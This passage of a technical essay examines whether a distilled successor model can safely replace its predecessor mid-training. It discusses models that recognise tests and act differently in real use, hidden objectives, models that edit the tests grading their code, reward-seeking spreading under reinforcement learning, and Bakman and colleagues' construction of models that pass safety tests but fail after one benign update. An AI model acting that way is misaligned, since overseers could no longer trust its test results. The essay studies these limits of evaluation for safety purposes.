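A model that can tell a test from real use causes a more serious failure. Being tested is then effectively part of the context, and every context the developer has sampled includes it. The successor could match its predecessor in every test and differ in real use, and the 3/n rule would still give 0.03%. This could happen without any intention to deceive if the model had learned different habits for text that looks like a benchmark.

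Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) uses *King Lear* to illustrate the problem with a test that its subjects recognize, since Lear's daughters knew he was judging their love. The researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) discusses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being evaluated, where steering the model's internal activations worked better than more complex methods. A developer could try to suppress a successor's awareness in the same way, but the test results would then strictly apply only to the steered model. In a mid-run replacement, a more direct precaution is to take the probe contexts from the run itself, in exactly the format the successor will see when training resumes.

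### From tokens to whole answers

A low disagreement rate per token can mean a high disagreement rate per answer. If the models disagree on 0.1% of tokens, independently at each position, the probability that a 1,000-token answer stays identical is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Forward KL divergence also accumulates, because its value for whole answers is the sum of the values at each token, averaged over the predecessor's answers. At 0.001 nats per token, it reaches 1 nat over 1,000 tokens.

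Disagreements are unlikely to be independent of one another. With the same rate of 0.1% per token, the share of identical answers could range from zero, if every answer contained exactly one disagreement, to 99.9%, if all the disagreements were concentrated in one answer in a thousand.

Comparing complete answers avoids the need to know how token disagreements are arranged. If disagreements are independent, keeping 99% of 1,000-token answers identical requires a disagreement rate of about 0.001% per token, and certifying that rate takes 300,000 independent token positions. The developer could instead compare 300 complete answers, which contain the same number of tokens. If all 300 are identical, the 3/n rule limits the share of answers that differ to 1%. This is a strict standard, because an answer that differs may be just as good.

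### Compounding error

Early disagreements can also lead to compounding error, the problem that on-policy distillation is meant to address. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how large the effect can be. Suppose a task has T steps, the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and a student departs from its teacher on a fraction ε of the situations that the teacher encounters. The student's total loss can then exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε, because there are T chances to make a first mistake and each can add a loss of up to T. For T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the limit is an extra loss of 10, compared with 0.1 if one mistake never led to another.

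Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that total error does grow this fast on some problems. They cite a task in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. The model makes mistakes at rate ε when the previous item is correct, but in use it has to rely on its own predictions. With the same T and ε as before, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

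Their remedy is DAgger, a forerunner of on-policy distillation. The student acts, the teacher labels every situation the student reached, and the student retrains on all the data collected so far. If the student then departs from the teacher at rate ε in the situations it encounters, the extra penalty is at most uTε, where u is the largest penalty one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can always recover with a penalty of 3, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.3. If the teacher cannot recover, as when a language model continues its student's repetition loops, u may be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

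Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that ordinary imitation of recorded runs can also avoid compounding error under certain conditions:

- The student trains on the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for predicting the next token.
- The student's architecture can represent the teacher exactly.
- The same parameters operate at every step, as they do in a language model.
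- The total reward for a run has a fixed maximum R, however long the run is.

The fixed maximum removes one factor of T, because a student that goes wrong early can lose no more than R. The other conditions remove the second factor. The logarithmic loss fits the probability of the whole run, and with shared parameters the number of recorded runs needed for a given accuracy does not grow with their length. For a teacher that always chooses the same action in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

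8R ln(2M/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs and M is the number of different policies that the student could learn. If the teacher chooses at random, the shortfall generally shrinks with √n instead of n. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not increase with the length of the task. It was also largely independent of length in a simplified language task, though those results were less clear-cut.

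The formula shows how error depends on length, but it cannot certify a large successor. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2^(16 billion) settings, so ln M could be about 11 billion, and the guarantee would mean nothing without tens of billions of recorded runs. The proof's more useful step in practice is that the two models have written the same text until their first disagreement, so the probability of finishing a run without a disagreement is the same whichever model writes it. Even if the 300 identical answers in the earlier example all came from the predecessor's records, they would still limit how often the successor departs from its predecessor when it writes for itself, though not how bad an answer gets after the first disagreement.

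A change of architecture is most likely to break the condition that the student can represent the teacher. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the gap between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole answers by squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P − √S)², which runs from 0 to 2. They show that the best available student can have a distance of ε² while next-token training finds one whose distance grows like ε² times the length of the answer. If the best possible distance is 0.0001, the trained student's could be around 0.1 for answers of 1,000 tokens. They prove that in the worst case any loss that adds up errors token by token has this problem, including the losses used in on-policy methods. A different estimator avoids it in theory but takes too much computation to be practical.

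Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) point to the same cause. When students could not see everything their teacher saw, errors grew strongly with task length for those trained on recorded runs, and less strongly for those trained with DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks where the student could represent the teacher, so the student's limits seem to matter more than a shortage of data.

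A noisy teacher adds a further difficulty if the developer wants the student to outdo it. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher that follows a good policy but takes a random wrong action a fraction η of the time. In the worst case, the number of recorded runs needed to learn the good policy grows like (1 − η)⁻ᵀ, where T is the number of steps in a run. With 1% noise and 1,000 steps, that factor is more than 20,000. Having the noisy teacher label the student's own runs avoids this exponential growth. In their tests on modular addition and school mathematics, a version of on-policy distillation clearly beat training on recorded answers when the teacher was noisy. The difficulty matters less for a plain replacement, which is supposed to match its predecessor and so should copy the noise too.

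### Distillation as a limit on changed predictions

Companies that regularly update a model in production have a related concern, which they call churn: predictions that change between versions on the same inputs. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, treat it as a constraint. They look for the classifier with the lowest loss on the true labels among those whose average divergence from the old model is at most ε. In the ideal case, where the new model can represent any function, the solution is a mixture:

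new model = λ × true probabilities + (1 − λ) × old model

Distillation produces the same mixture if the developer trains the new model on a blend of the true labels and the old model's outputs. Setting λ to 0 gives the pure copying used in the matching stage, and a larger λ lets the new model correct more of the old model's errors.

They also bound λ. For KL divergence, λ is at most √(2ε/D), where ε is the allowed churn and D is the squared sum of absolute differences between the true probabilities and the old model's, averaged over contexts. If D is 0.04 and the developer allows a churn of 0.005 nats, λ can be at most 0.5. For the same churn, the maximum weight on the true probabilities is lower when the old model is worse.

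Jiang and colleagues prove that, with finite data, their procedure returns a classifier whose true churn is at most ε + Δ, where Δ limits how far churn in the sample can differ from true churn. Δ must hold for every classifier that training might have returned, so it grows with the variety of those classifiers. It shrinks as n increases. They expect Δ to be smaller than the corresponding margin for accuracy because the old model's probabilities are less noisy than individual labels. They also prove that the classifier's loss on the true labels is close to the best achievable under the constraint, but this guarantee weakens in proportion to 1/ε as the developer demands less churn.

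This theorem makes several assumptions that may not hold for a real replacement. The set of possible classifiers must contain the old model and all mixtures of classifiers in the set, which is generally untrue of neural networks with a fixed architecture. The loss must be bounded, but cross-entropy is unbounded unless the developer sets a minimum probability. The proof covers a weighted combination of several classifiers, whereas the experiments used a single one. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) explains that research on churn also normally assumes that old and new data come from the same distribution, so any change in predictions must come from the update. Like the 3/n rule, the churn limit is therefore not guaranteed to hold when the contexts in use come from a different distribution than those in the test.

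Jiang and colleagues also analyse an older method that copies the old model only where its answer is correct. This method can create churn even when the old model has nothing to correct. Suppose the old model gives two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and these are exactly right. With one choice of settings, Jiang and colleagues' formula gives a new model with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52, which ranks the less likely label first. Full distillation would have left the probabilities unchanged.

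### Searching for differences

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare differences. If the models disagree on one context in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including a disagreement. A tester who suspects where the difference lies might find it within a few prompts.

Language models can do much of this searching. In one approach, another language model compares both models' answers to a fixed set of prompts and proposes differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this worked about as well as a more elaborate method based on interpretable features, judged by how interesting the proposed differences were and how well they generalised. But a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences for the same reason a random sample can.

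Researchers at Google DeepMind built agents that write their own prompts to compare two models. An agent has up to ten turns, and in each it can request several answers from both models. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise. They ran it from 50 starting prompts for each pair of models. When it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, it found that only 2.5 Pro tended to add suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons. Gemini 3 Flash reused the name "Elias Thorne" in short stories about brave professionals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied its names.

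The researchers also tested the agents on differences that the researchers had planted. One model avoided the letter "e" whenever a prompt contained quotation marks. Only 6 of the 50 starting prompts contained them, but an agent identified both the behaviour and its trigger. Agents were generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger, and they rarely reported differences between identical models.

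The agents were less successful with a version of Gemma trained to assume that its user is female. They correctly reported that the model wrote shorter answers and no longer described itself as an AI in safety-critical situations, but they never found the assumption about gender. The researchers think side effects of the training made other differences more conspicuous. A distilled successor may also have many harmless differences, which could hide an important one in the same way.

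Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes rare differences more frequent by exaggerating them. Its method was designed to compare a model before and after post-training, but it could also compare a predecessor with a successor that uses the same tokenizer. It works on the scores that the networks convert into probabilities. The amplified score is

successor's score + α × (successor's score − predecessor's score)

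If the predecessor gives a token a probability of 0.01% and the successor gives it 0.1%, amplifying the difference with α set to 1 raises the token's probability to about 1%. The successor would not normally write the amplified text, so the developer still has to check whether the behaviour occurs without amplification.

The old model's uncertainty only partly indicates which prompts to test first. Sheng and Lu found that the correct answers lost in an update were not just the ones the old model had been most uncertain about, and that its uncertainty was a weaker guide on harder tasks. Testing only the prompts on which the predecessor was uncertain would therefore miss some regressions.

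One confirmed difference proves that the models are not equivalent, however many other prompts they agree on. But an agent's search for differences cannot show how common they are. The agent chose prompts that looked likely to reveal differences, so finding 30 in 500 prompts does not imply that the models differ on 6% of prompts in use. Finding none may mean only that the search was weak, and the 3/n rule does not apply because the prompts are not a random sample.

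A developer who finds a difference between the two models can estimate how common it is by defining it precisely and counting how often it appears in a fresh random sample. They can also direct part of the test at suspected weaknesses without losing the bound. To do this, they draw half the contexts from the probe distribution and half from a distribution that favours suspicious cases, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This requires knowing each sampled context's probability under both distributions. No weight exceeds 2, so the Hoeffding margin at most doubles, while rare cases appear far more often. The developer can't apply this correction to prompts that an agent improvises, because their probabilities are unknown.

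## Why can models with identical outputs learn differently?

Even if a developer could compare the two models on every possible context and found that their outputs always matched, the next update could still affect them differently, because it acts on their parameters, which may differ. Two models small enough to train by hand show how this happens.

### The same outputs, but faster learning

Consider a model that multiplies its input x by two weights in turn:

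f(x) = w₂ × w₁ × x

One version has the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and another has (0.1, 10). Both pairs multiply to 1, so both versions output x for every input x.

Both models now train on a single example, x = 1 with a target of 2, using half the squared error as the loss. Each model's error is 1 − 2 = −1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight, so one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 adds 0.01 × w₂ to w₁ and 0.01 × w₁ to w₂.

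| Weights before the step | Weights after the step | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.01, 1.01) | 1.02 |
| (0.1, 10) | (0.2, 10.001) | 2.00 |

The (0.1, 10) version reaches the target in one step, while the (1, 1) version covers 2% of the distance. The large w₂ makes the gradient for w₁ ten times larger and makes any change in w₁ affect the output ten times as much.

A learning rate that suits one version can make the other diverge. At a rate of 0.03, the (1, 1) version moves to 1.06. The (0.1, 10) version overshoots to 4, then swings to −2, and gets further from the target with every step. A developer who keeps the predecessor's learning-rate schedule could have this problem even with a successor that matches perfectly.

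Adam rescales each gradient, which narrows the difference but does not remove it. If its running averages start at zero, Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, regardless of gradient size. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two models' outputs become 1.02 and 1.10.

### The same outputs, but different side effects

The next example has two contexts, a and b. The model represents each context internally as a pair of numbers, u. To compute its output, v·u, it multiplies each entry of u by the matching entry of v, a pair of output weights, and adds the results. The weights v start at (1, 0), and training changes only v.

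| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of a | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Representation of b | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Output on a and b before training | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| v after one step on a | (1.1, 0) | (1.1, 0.3) |
| Output on a and b after the step | 1.1 and 0 | 2.0 and 0.9 |

The target output on context a is 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The error is again −1, so the training step adds 0.1 × u to v, where u is the model's representation of a. Neither model trains on b, but Model 2's output on b rises from 0 to 0.9.

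Model 2 represents a and b with the same large second number. Before training, v gives that number a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect any output and comparing outputs can't reveal it. Training on a makes the weight nonzero, which also changes the output on b. In a language model, a might be a coding exercise and b a request for medical advice.

Lowering Model 2's learning rate would not make it learn like Model 1. At a tenth of the rate, Model 2's output on context a moves to 1.1, as Model 1's did at the full rate, but its output on b still rises to 0.09.

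### The tangent kernel

A single formula covers both examples. Let θ stand for the parameters in training. The tangent kernel for two inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = Σ [∂f(x)/∂θ] × [∂f(x′)/∂θ]

with the sum running over all these parameters. Each term multiplies the sensitivity of the output on x to a parameter by the sensitivity of the output on x′ to the same parameter. A gradient step on x′ with target y′ moves each parameter by η × (y′ − f(x′)) × ∂f(x′)/∂θ, where η is the learning rate. To first order, the output on x therefore changes by

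η × K(x, x′) × (y′ − f(x′))

The developer sets the learning rate, η, and two models with identical outputs have the same error, y′ − f(x′). If η is also the same, any first-order difference in how they respond to a training step must come from K.

In the two-weight model, the derivatives of the output with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂x and w₁x, so K(x, x′) = (w₁² + w₂²)xx′. For x = x′ = 1, K is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for (0.1, 10). Multiplying these by 0.01 gives the changes of about 0.02 and 1.00 in the table. In the two-context model, the derivative with respect to v is the representation u, so K(a, b) is the dot product of the two representations. This is 0 for Model 1 and 9 for Model 2. Multiplying 9 by 0.1 gives the rise of 0.9.

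A language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, so K becomes a table with an entry for each pair of tokens, and the error becomes the gradient of the loss with respect to each score. Two models that agree on every output still receive the same correction, but each model's K determines how far that correction moves its scores and what else it changes.

The kernel also changes during training. In the (1, 1) version, it rises from 2 to 4 by the time the output reaches 2. Even if two models had the same kernel when training resumed, only their first update would be guaranteed to have the same effect, and only to first order.

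### What Bakman and colleagues proved

The impossibility proof by Bakman and colleagues relies on this freedom. They start from a set of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions paired with a helpful answer, and define two properties:

- A model is **statically aligned** if it never gives a forbidden output.
- A model is **robustly aligned** with respect to some update data if it still never gives a forbidden output after one gradient step on that data, whatever the size of the step.

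A step of size zero leaves the model unchanged, so every robustly aligned model is also statically aligned. The paper's first theorem shows that, for any non-empty set of forbidden pairs and any non-empty update data, a model can be statically aligned without being robustly aligned, even if the data has no connection to the forbidden pairs. It also shows that no method that only queries a model can certify it as robustly aligned.

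The proof splits the network's final linear layer into a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, and inserts an invertible matrix A and its inverse between them:

W₂W₁ = W₂A⁻¹AW₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

A network with the layers AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ has the same output as the original for every input. But training updates the two layers separately, and A affects both gradients. Let x₀ be the input from a forbidden pair, let x̄ be the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its error, and let M = AᵀA. One step changes the output on x₀ by

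−η [(x̄·x₀) W₂M⁻¹W₂ᵀ + x̄ᵀW₁ᵀMW₁x₀] + (a term in η² that does not depend on A)

The expression in square brackets is a sum over the training inputs, where each term is the tangent kernel between x₀ and that input multiplied by the error on that input. The choice of A affects the kernel but not the model's current outputs.

Both worked examples use this construction. Setting A to the number 0.1 turns the weights (1, 1) into (0.1, 10). Setting A to the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (3, 3) turns Model 1's representations into Model 2's and leaves v at (1, 0).

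Replacing the second row with (1, t) gives a family of models that all output 1 on a and 0 on b. The same training step moves every model's output on a to 1.2, but it moves the output on b to 0.1 × t, which is 7 when t = 70 and −7 when t = −70. Whoever chooses t can therefore decide in advance what the model will output on b after the update.

The formal version of the theorem makes several assumptions:

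- The update is one gradient step on the squared error.
- The output is a single number.
- Only the last two layers change, and there are at least two hidden units between them.
- The model makes some error on the update data.
- The vector x̄ is not at right angles to x₀, and their hidden representations, W₁x̄ and W₁x₀, do not lie along the same line.

With only one hidden unit, all representations lie along one line. In the two-weight model, A can therefore change how fast the output moves but not its direction. Bakman and colleagues say they use squared error only for convenience and that the result extends to a broader class of losses.

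The second theorem shows that a single update can move the outputs on m different inputs to m chosen values if the layer has slightly more than m hidden units and the inputs' representations are varied enough. The number of forbidden outputs that can stay hidden in a model this way and appear after one update therefore grows in proportion to the layer's width, and has no upper limit if the network can be arbitrarily wide.

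Even unlimited testing of a fixed model cannot settle whether it will remain safe after the update, because the verdict depends only on the model's answers. Two models that give the same answers to every question will receive the same verdict, even if the tester chooses each question based on earlier answers. If one would remain safe after the update and the other would not, the verdict is wrong for one of them. A larger sample lowers the 3/n limit on disagreement but does not reduce the uncertainty about safety after the update.

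### The cost of judging by behaviour alone

A developer who cannot be certain may still have to decide whether to keep an update. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) study this decision for language models that write their own training tasks. Their Proposition 1 covers any rule that uses only the model's behaviour before the update. For any amount Δ, they construct two situations that such a rule cannot distinguish, although the update improves the model by Δ in one and worsens it by Δ in the other.

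The proof needs only one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. The training loss is c + θ in one situation and c − θ in the other, where c is a constant. Both losses equal c at the start, but their gradients are +1 and −1, so one step with learning rate η moves θ to −η in the first situation and +η in the second. A separate test loss, c′ + (Δ/η)θ with c′ also constant, measures performance. The step lowers this test loss by Δ in the first situation and raises it by Δ in the second.

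Because the rule has the same information in both situations, it must keep the update with the same probability, p. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the better choice, on average:

- If the update helps, the regret is (1 − p)Δ.
- If the update harms, the regret is pΔ.

The two regrets add up to Δ, so at least one is Δ/2 or more. Therefore, no rule that uses only the model's current behaviour can have a lower worst-case regret than flipping a coin, which gives exactly Δ/2 in both situations.

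Two models with identical outputs could create the same dilemma. In the family of two-context models, if a higher output on b is desirable, the step on a helps when t is positive and harms when t is negative. But this result holds only if the rule cannot use the gradients. A developer who owns both models can compute them, so the proposition measures how much is lost by relying on behaviour alone.

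Yang and colleagues also examined 96 real updates on tasks whose answers they had verified. Sixty of them did not make correct answers to held-out questions more likely. Nobody had designed these updates to mislead, so the gap between how promising a task looks and what a model learns from it also occurs in ordinary training. The researchers did not compare pairs of matched models, so these results do not show how often two such models would respond differently to training.

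### How rare behaviour can spread

Real successors do not match their predecessors exactly, and reinforcement learning can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Suppose 0.01% of the successor's answers contain an unwanted behaviour, such as editing the tests that grade its code. A developer who checks 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of finding no examples of it.

Suppose also that the behaviour earns extra reward, and that each training step multiplies its odds by e^0.05, or about 1.05. The odds of a behaviour with probability p are p/(1 − p), so after t steps they are about

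0.0001 × e^(0.05t)

The replacement shows the behaviour in 1% of its answers after 92 steps, 10% after 140, 50% after 184 and 90% after 228. If the predecessor had started with the behaviour in one answer in a million, it would show the behaviour in only 1% of its answers at step 184. The two models would differ in fewer than one answer in 10,000 at the swap, and in about half of their answers 184 steps later.

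More testing would do little to rule this out, because the time the behaviour takes to become common depends on the logarithm of its starting probability. Making it a hundred times rarer delays it by only 92 steps. Its starting odds would have to be below e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²², to keep it below 50% for 1,000 steps, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and test it on several reinforcement-learning setups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as figuring out what the grader will reward.

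A simpler model in the forum post *Physics of RL* similarly suggests that reward-seeking can start out less likely and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough. Another toy model, in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, illustrates how the starting model can shape later training through "rich-get-richer" dynamics. When a model is replaced mid-run, the successor becomes the starting model for the rest of training.

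A fixed multiplier probably overstates how fast very rare behaviour grows, because a model seldom receives direct feedback on behaviour it seldom shows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers predicted the spread of behaviours from two quantities, how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much reward favoured it. In their formula, a behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch by

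k × p × Ā

where k is a constant for the training recipe, p is the share of answers that show the behaviour and Ā is the average advantage of those answers. If the log-weight is the logarithm of the odds and k × Ā stays at 0.1, the behaviour gains 0.05 per step when it appears in half of all answers, but only 0.00001 when it appears in 0.01%. Growing from 0.01% to 50% would then take about 100,000 steps instead of 184. Starting from 1%, it would take about 1,000.

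But rare behaviour can also grow when training rewards other, more common answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how the probability of each answer changes in reinforcement learning. Without its noise terms and a correction for older data, the growth rate of answer i is

η × Σ P(j) × K(i, j) × A(j)

The sum runs over the answers j that the model might write, P(j) and A(j) are the probability and advantage of each, and K(i, j) is a kernel that measures how much training on j affects i. The probability of answer i affects this rate only through the term j = i. An answer that the model almost never writes can therefore become steadily more likely if K links it to common answers that earn reward.

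The two mechanisms, different kernels and amplification, can combine. Suppose both models give a rewarded answer half the time, with an advantage of 1, and η is 0.1. If the successor's kernel between that answer and the unwanted behaviour is 1, the behaviour grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.05, as in the earlier example. If the predecessor's kernel is 0, training on the same answer does not affect the behaviour, so the two models could diverge even if they started with the same probabilities.

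Amplification also affects useful behaviour. *Select and Improve* (2026) links much of the gain from reinforcement learning to selecting different strategies for different problems from among those the model saw in pretraining. A successor that learned only from its predecessor's answers may never have seen the strategies its predecessor rarely used, so later training would have nothing to amplify.

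### Does ordinary distillation produce such models?

One objection is that these theorems show only that such models exist. Bakman and colleagues choose A to produce a particular result and do not claim that such models are common in standard training. A developer who simply trains a successor to copy its predecessor has no reason to expect such an unusual A.

Research on simple networks gives this objection some support. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible loss on a dataset. These sets vary so widely that they could pick weights that arranged the network's internal representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly.

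Braun and colleagues prove that if the network also has the smallest possible weights, measured by the sum of their squares, the data fixes its internal representations except for rotations and reflections. These cancel out in the formula for the tangent kernel, so two such networks that compute the same function have the same kernel and respond in the same way to a small update.

Many developers use weight decay, which pushes training towards small weights. In the two-weight example, the squared weights add up to 2 for (1, 1) and 100.01 for (0.1, 10), so weight decay would favour (1, 1), the slower learner. It would also favour Model 1 over Model 2 if training could change their representations. So extreme cases like those in the theorems seem unlikely to arise by accident in a network trained with weight decay.

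This support is limited, because real networks are not linear and training rarely reaches the smallest possible weights. The result also compares only networks of the same design, so it does not apply if the architecture has changed. Braun and colleagues also found that neither good performance on new data nor tolerance of noisy inputs restricts the internal representations in this way. A successor could therefore pass a test on held-out contexts and still have a very different kernel from its predecessor.

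Ordinary distillation can also produce differences that are gradual and far milder than a collapse after a single step. Lee and colleagues' two matched students learned Korean at different speeds, although nobody had trained them to. They differed because they started from different weights, as a predecessor and a fresh successor do.

The objection therefore makes a sudden collapse less likely, but it still does not guarantee that the successor will respond to training as its predecessor would have. Proving that would require an assumption about the successor's parameters or how it was trained, because its outputs alone are not enough. The objection is also weaker against amplification, which requires no special arrangement of weights, only a small difference in how often the two models do something that later earns reward. Imperfect copying can easily leave such a difference.

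## What happens when matching models are trained further?

Several research groups have taken models that behaved alike, given them the same further training and compared the results. In some experiments the models' outputs were nearly identical beforehand, while in others only their test scores were similar. The case that matters most for a mid-run replacement, in which closely matched models differ by accident, has the least evidence.

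### Models built to change after one update

To see whether the worst case in their theorems can occur in language models, Bakman and colleagues trained altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B that would pass safety tests and then fail them after one harmless training step. The harmless step used 32 general instruction-following examples from Alpaca, a public dataset, and the ordinary version of each model went through the same step for comparison. For Llama, the results were:

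| Test | Ordinary model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% before, 97.3% after | 95.4% before, 8.5% after |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 58.8% before, 58.2% after | 54.9% before, 6.2% after |
| "Private" facts about invented authors revealed | 0% before, 0% after | 0% before, 100% after |

The trivia test measures honesty here, because the update made the altered model give deliberately false answers. The altered Mistral model behaved similarly, with safe answers on AdvBench falling from 94.8% to 4.4%.

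The failure depended on the data in the update and the size of the step. Other examples from Alpaca triggered it almost as well. With Dolly, a different instruction-following dataset, Llama's safe answers fell to 22.3% but its trivia accuracy hardly moved. After a step on school mathematics problems, the altered model still gave safe answers 92.3% of the time. With steps a tenth as large, the researchers could not produce a convincing example, because the altered models either did badly on the tests from the start or did not change.

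These models matched in their test scores, but not in every output. Bakman and colleagues concede that a thorough enough test might tell an altered model from an ordinary one, but reply that whoever builds the altered model could include the test questions in its training. That is a good reply if someone is trying to deceive the tester, but nobody is trying to do that when a developer trains its own successor.

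Bakman and colleagues also tested whether models with more parameters can hide more sequences. They attached small trainable add-ons of four sizes to the Llama model and counted how many random sequences it could conceal before an update and produce after it. The count rose roughly in proportion to the add-on's size, which supports the theorem about trainable parameters. They describe this as an effect of model scale, but every test used the same 3-billion-parameter model, so the result doesn't show that larger language models can hide more.

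The ordinary models better show what might happen by accident. One training step on any of the four datasets changed the ordinary Llama's safety and trivia scores by at most 1.3 percentage points. The ordinary Mistral changed more, and its share of safe answers on AdvBench fell by as much as 6.6 points. The experiment tested only one step, though, and a resumed training run takes thousands.

### Models matched by distillation

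The English and Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues is the most direct test of whether matching models learn alike. Both students matched the English-only teacher, but only the student with fresh weights then learned Korean as slowly as the teacher. All three models had 100 million parameters.

The text used for matching included both Korean and English, so the students learned to copy the teacher's ignorance of Korean. The later difference between them therefore can't be due to probe contexts that left Korean out. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates. They compared each model's best result at each point, so an unsuitable learning rate doesn't explain the difference either.

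Models of 300 million parameters showed the same pattern when the missing skill was multiplication and division.

One of the researchers suggests in the forum post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* that training only had to reconnect the knowledge of Korean already in the bilingual weights to the outputs, whereas the fresh student had to learn Korean from scratch.

The fresh student and its teacher are the closest thing here to a successor and its predecessor. They learned at a similar pace, which is encouraging for developers who want training to continue as before, but the comparison covers only one skill, which neither model had at the start.

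In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues used three standard "unlearning" methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled this predecessor into a fresh network of the same design. When they trained both on Korean text, the predecessor recovered its Korean quickly. The distilled successor took much longer, and in some cases was nearly as slow as a model that had never been trained on Korean.

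This difference is welcome if the developer wants to get rid of a dangerous skill, but it could be a drawback in a different replacement. Suppose the predecessor once learned to use a search tool, and the current training stage never uses one. A fresh successor could match all of the predecessor's current outputs and still have to learn to use the tool from scratch when a later stage needs it.

The researchers also tried keeping part of the old weights. They started the student from

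(1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

where α sets how much of the old network to discard and β sets the size of the noise. They then distilled the suppressed model into this damaged copy. Across five random seeds, higher values of α made the removed skill harder to relearn and the original behaviour more expensive to restore. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. How differently a successor learns can thus depend on how much of its predecessor's weights it keeps, even when both models behave alike at the start.

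The evidence is weaker for larger models. In Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model's average score on a general knowledge benchmark was 4.88% lower. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. In the smaller experiments, copying the suppressed model took as many updates as pretraining, which few developers could manage in the middle of a run.

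*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used distillation to remove visual knowledge from a model that handles images and text. Retraining on a fifth of the removed data raised accuracy on that knowledge only from 29.3% to 30.6%, though larger shares recovered more. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that how far the weights have moved predicts resistance to relearning less well than whether the change concentrates on the weights that matter for the unwanted skill and spares the rest. Random damage can move weights a long way while ruining the model's other abilities. Comparing outputs can't show where the change is concentrated, because that information is in the parameters.

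### Models that match on several benchmarks

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a difference between models they had not deliberately trained to diverge. They started with an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, taken after 49 billion tokens of training. They trained six copies of it on another 500 million tokens each, using one kind of text per copy, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all six copies the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

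Before further training, the web copy and the safety copy were within about a percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability, and the safety copy was not ahead on any of them. The researchers then trained every copy on the same 60,000 pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimization. This lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0, averaged over three benchmarks. The 8.2-point gap had a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds, so it is unlikely to be chance.

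The same gap appeared when the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to teach the two copies to find greatest common divisors. Both learned the task equally well, but the safety copy kept much more of its tendency to refuse, which a developer could not have seen from the reward alone.

The effect also appeared in a second family of models. It required the safety text to come last, and it nearly vanished when the 500 million tokens amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of earlier training. The other four copies kept at most slightly more refusal than the web copy, although they may have differed from it in ways that a refusal test doesn't measure.

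These copies shared most of their training history, unlike a predecessor and a fresh successor, but Lu and colleagues matched average scores, while distillation matches the outputs themselves. It is hard to say which difference matters more. Their result still gives developers a reason to choose the matching data carefully, because a successor trains on it last before the run resumes. Lu and colleagues did not test distillation data, but its content could plausibly affect what later training erodes.

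### Models that match only in score

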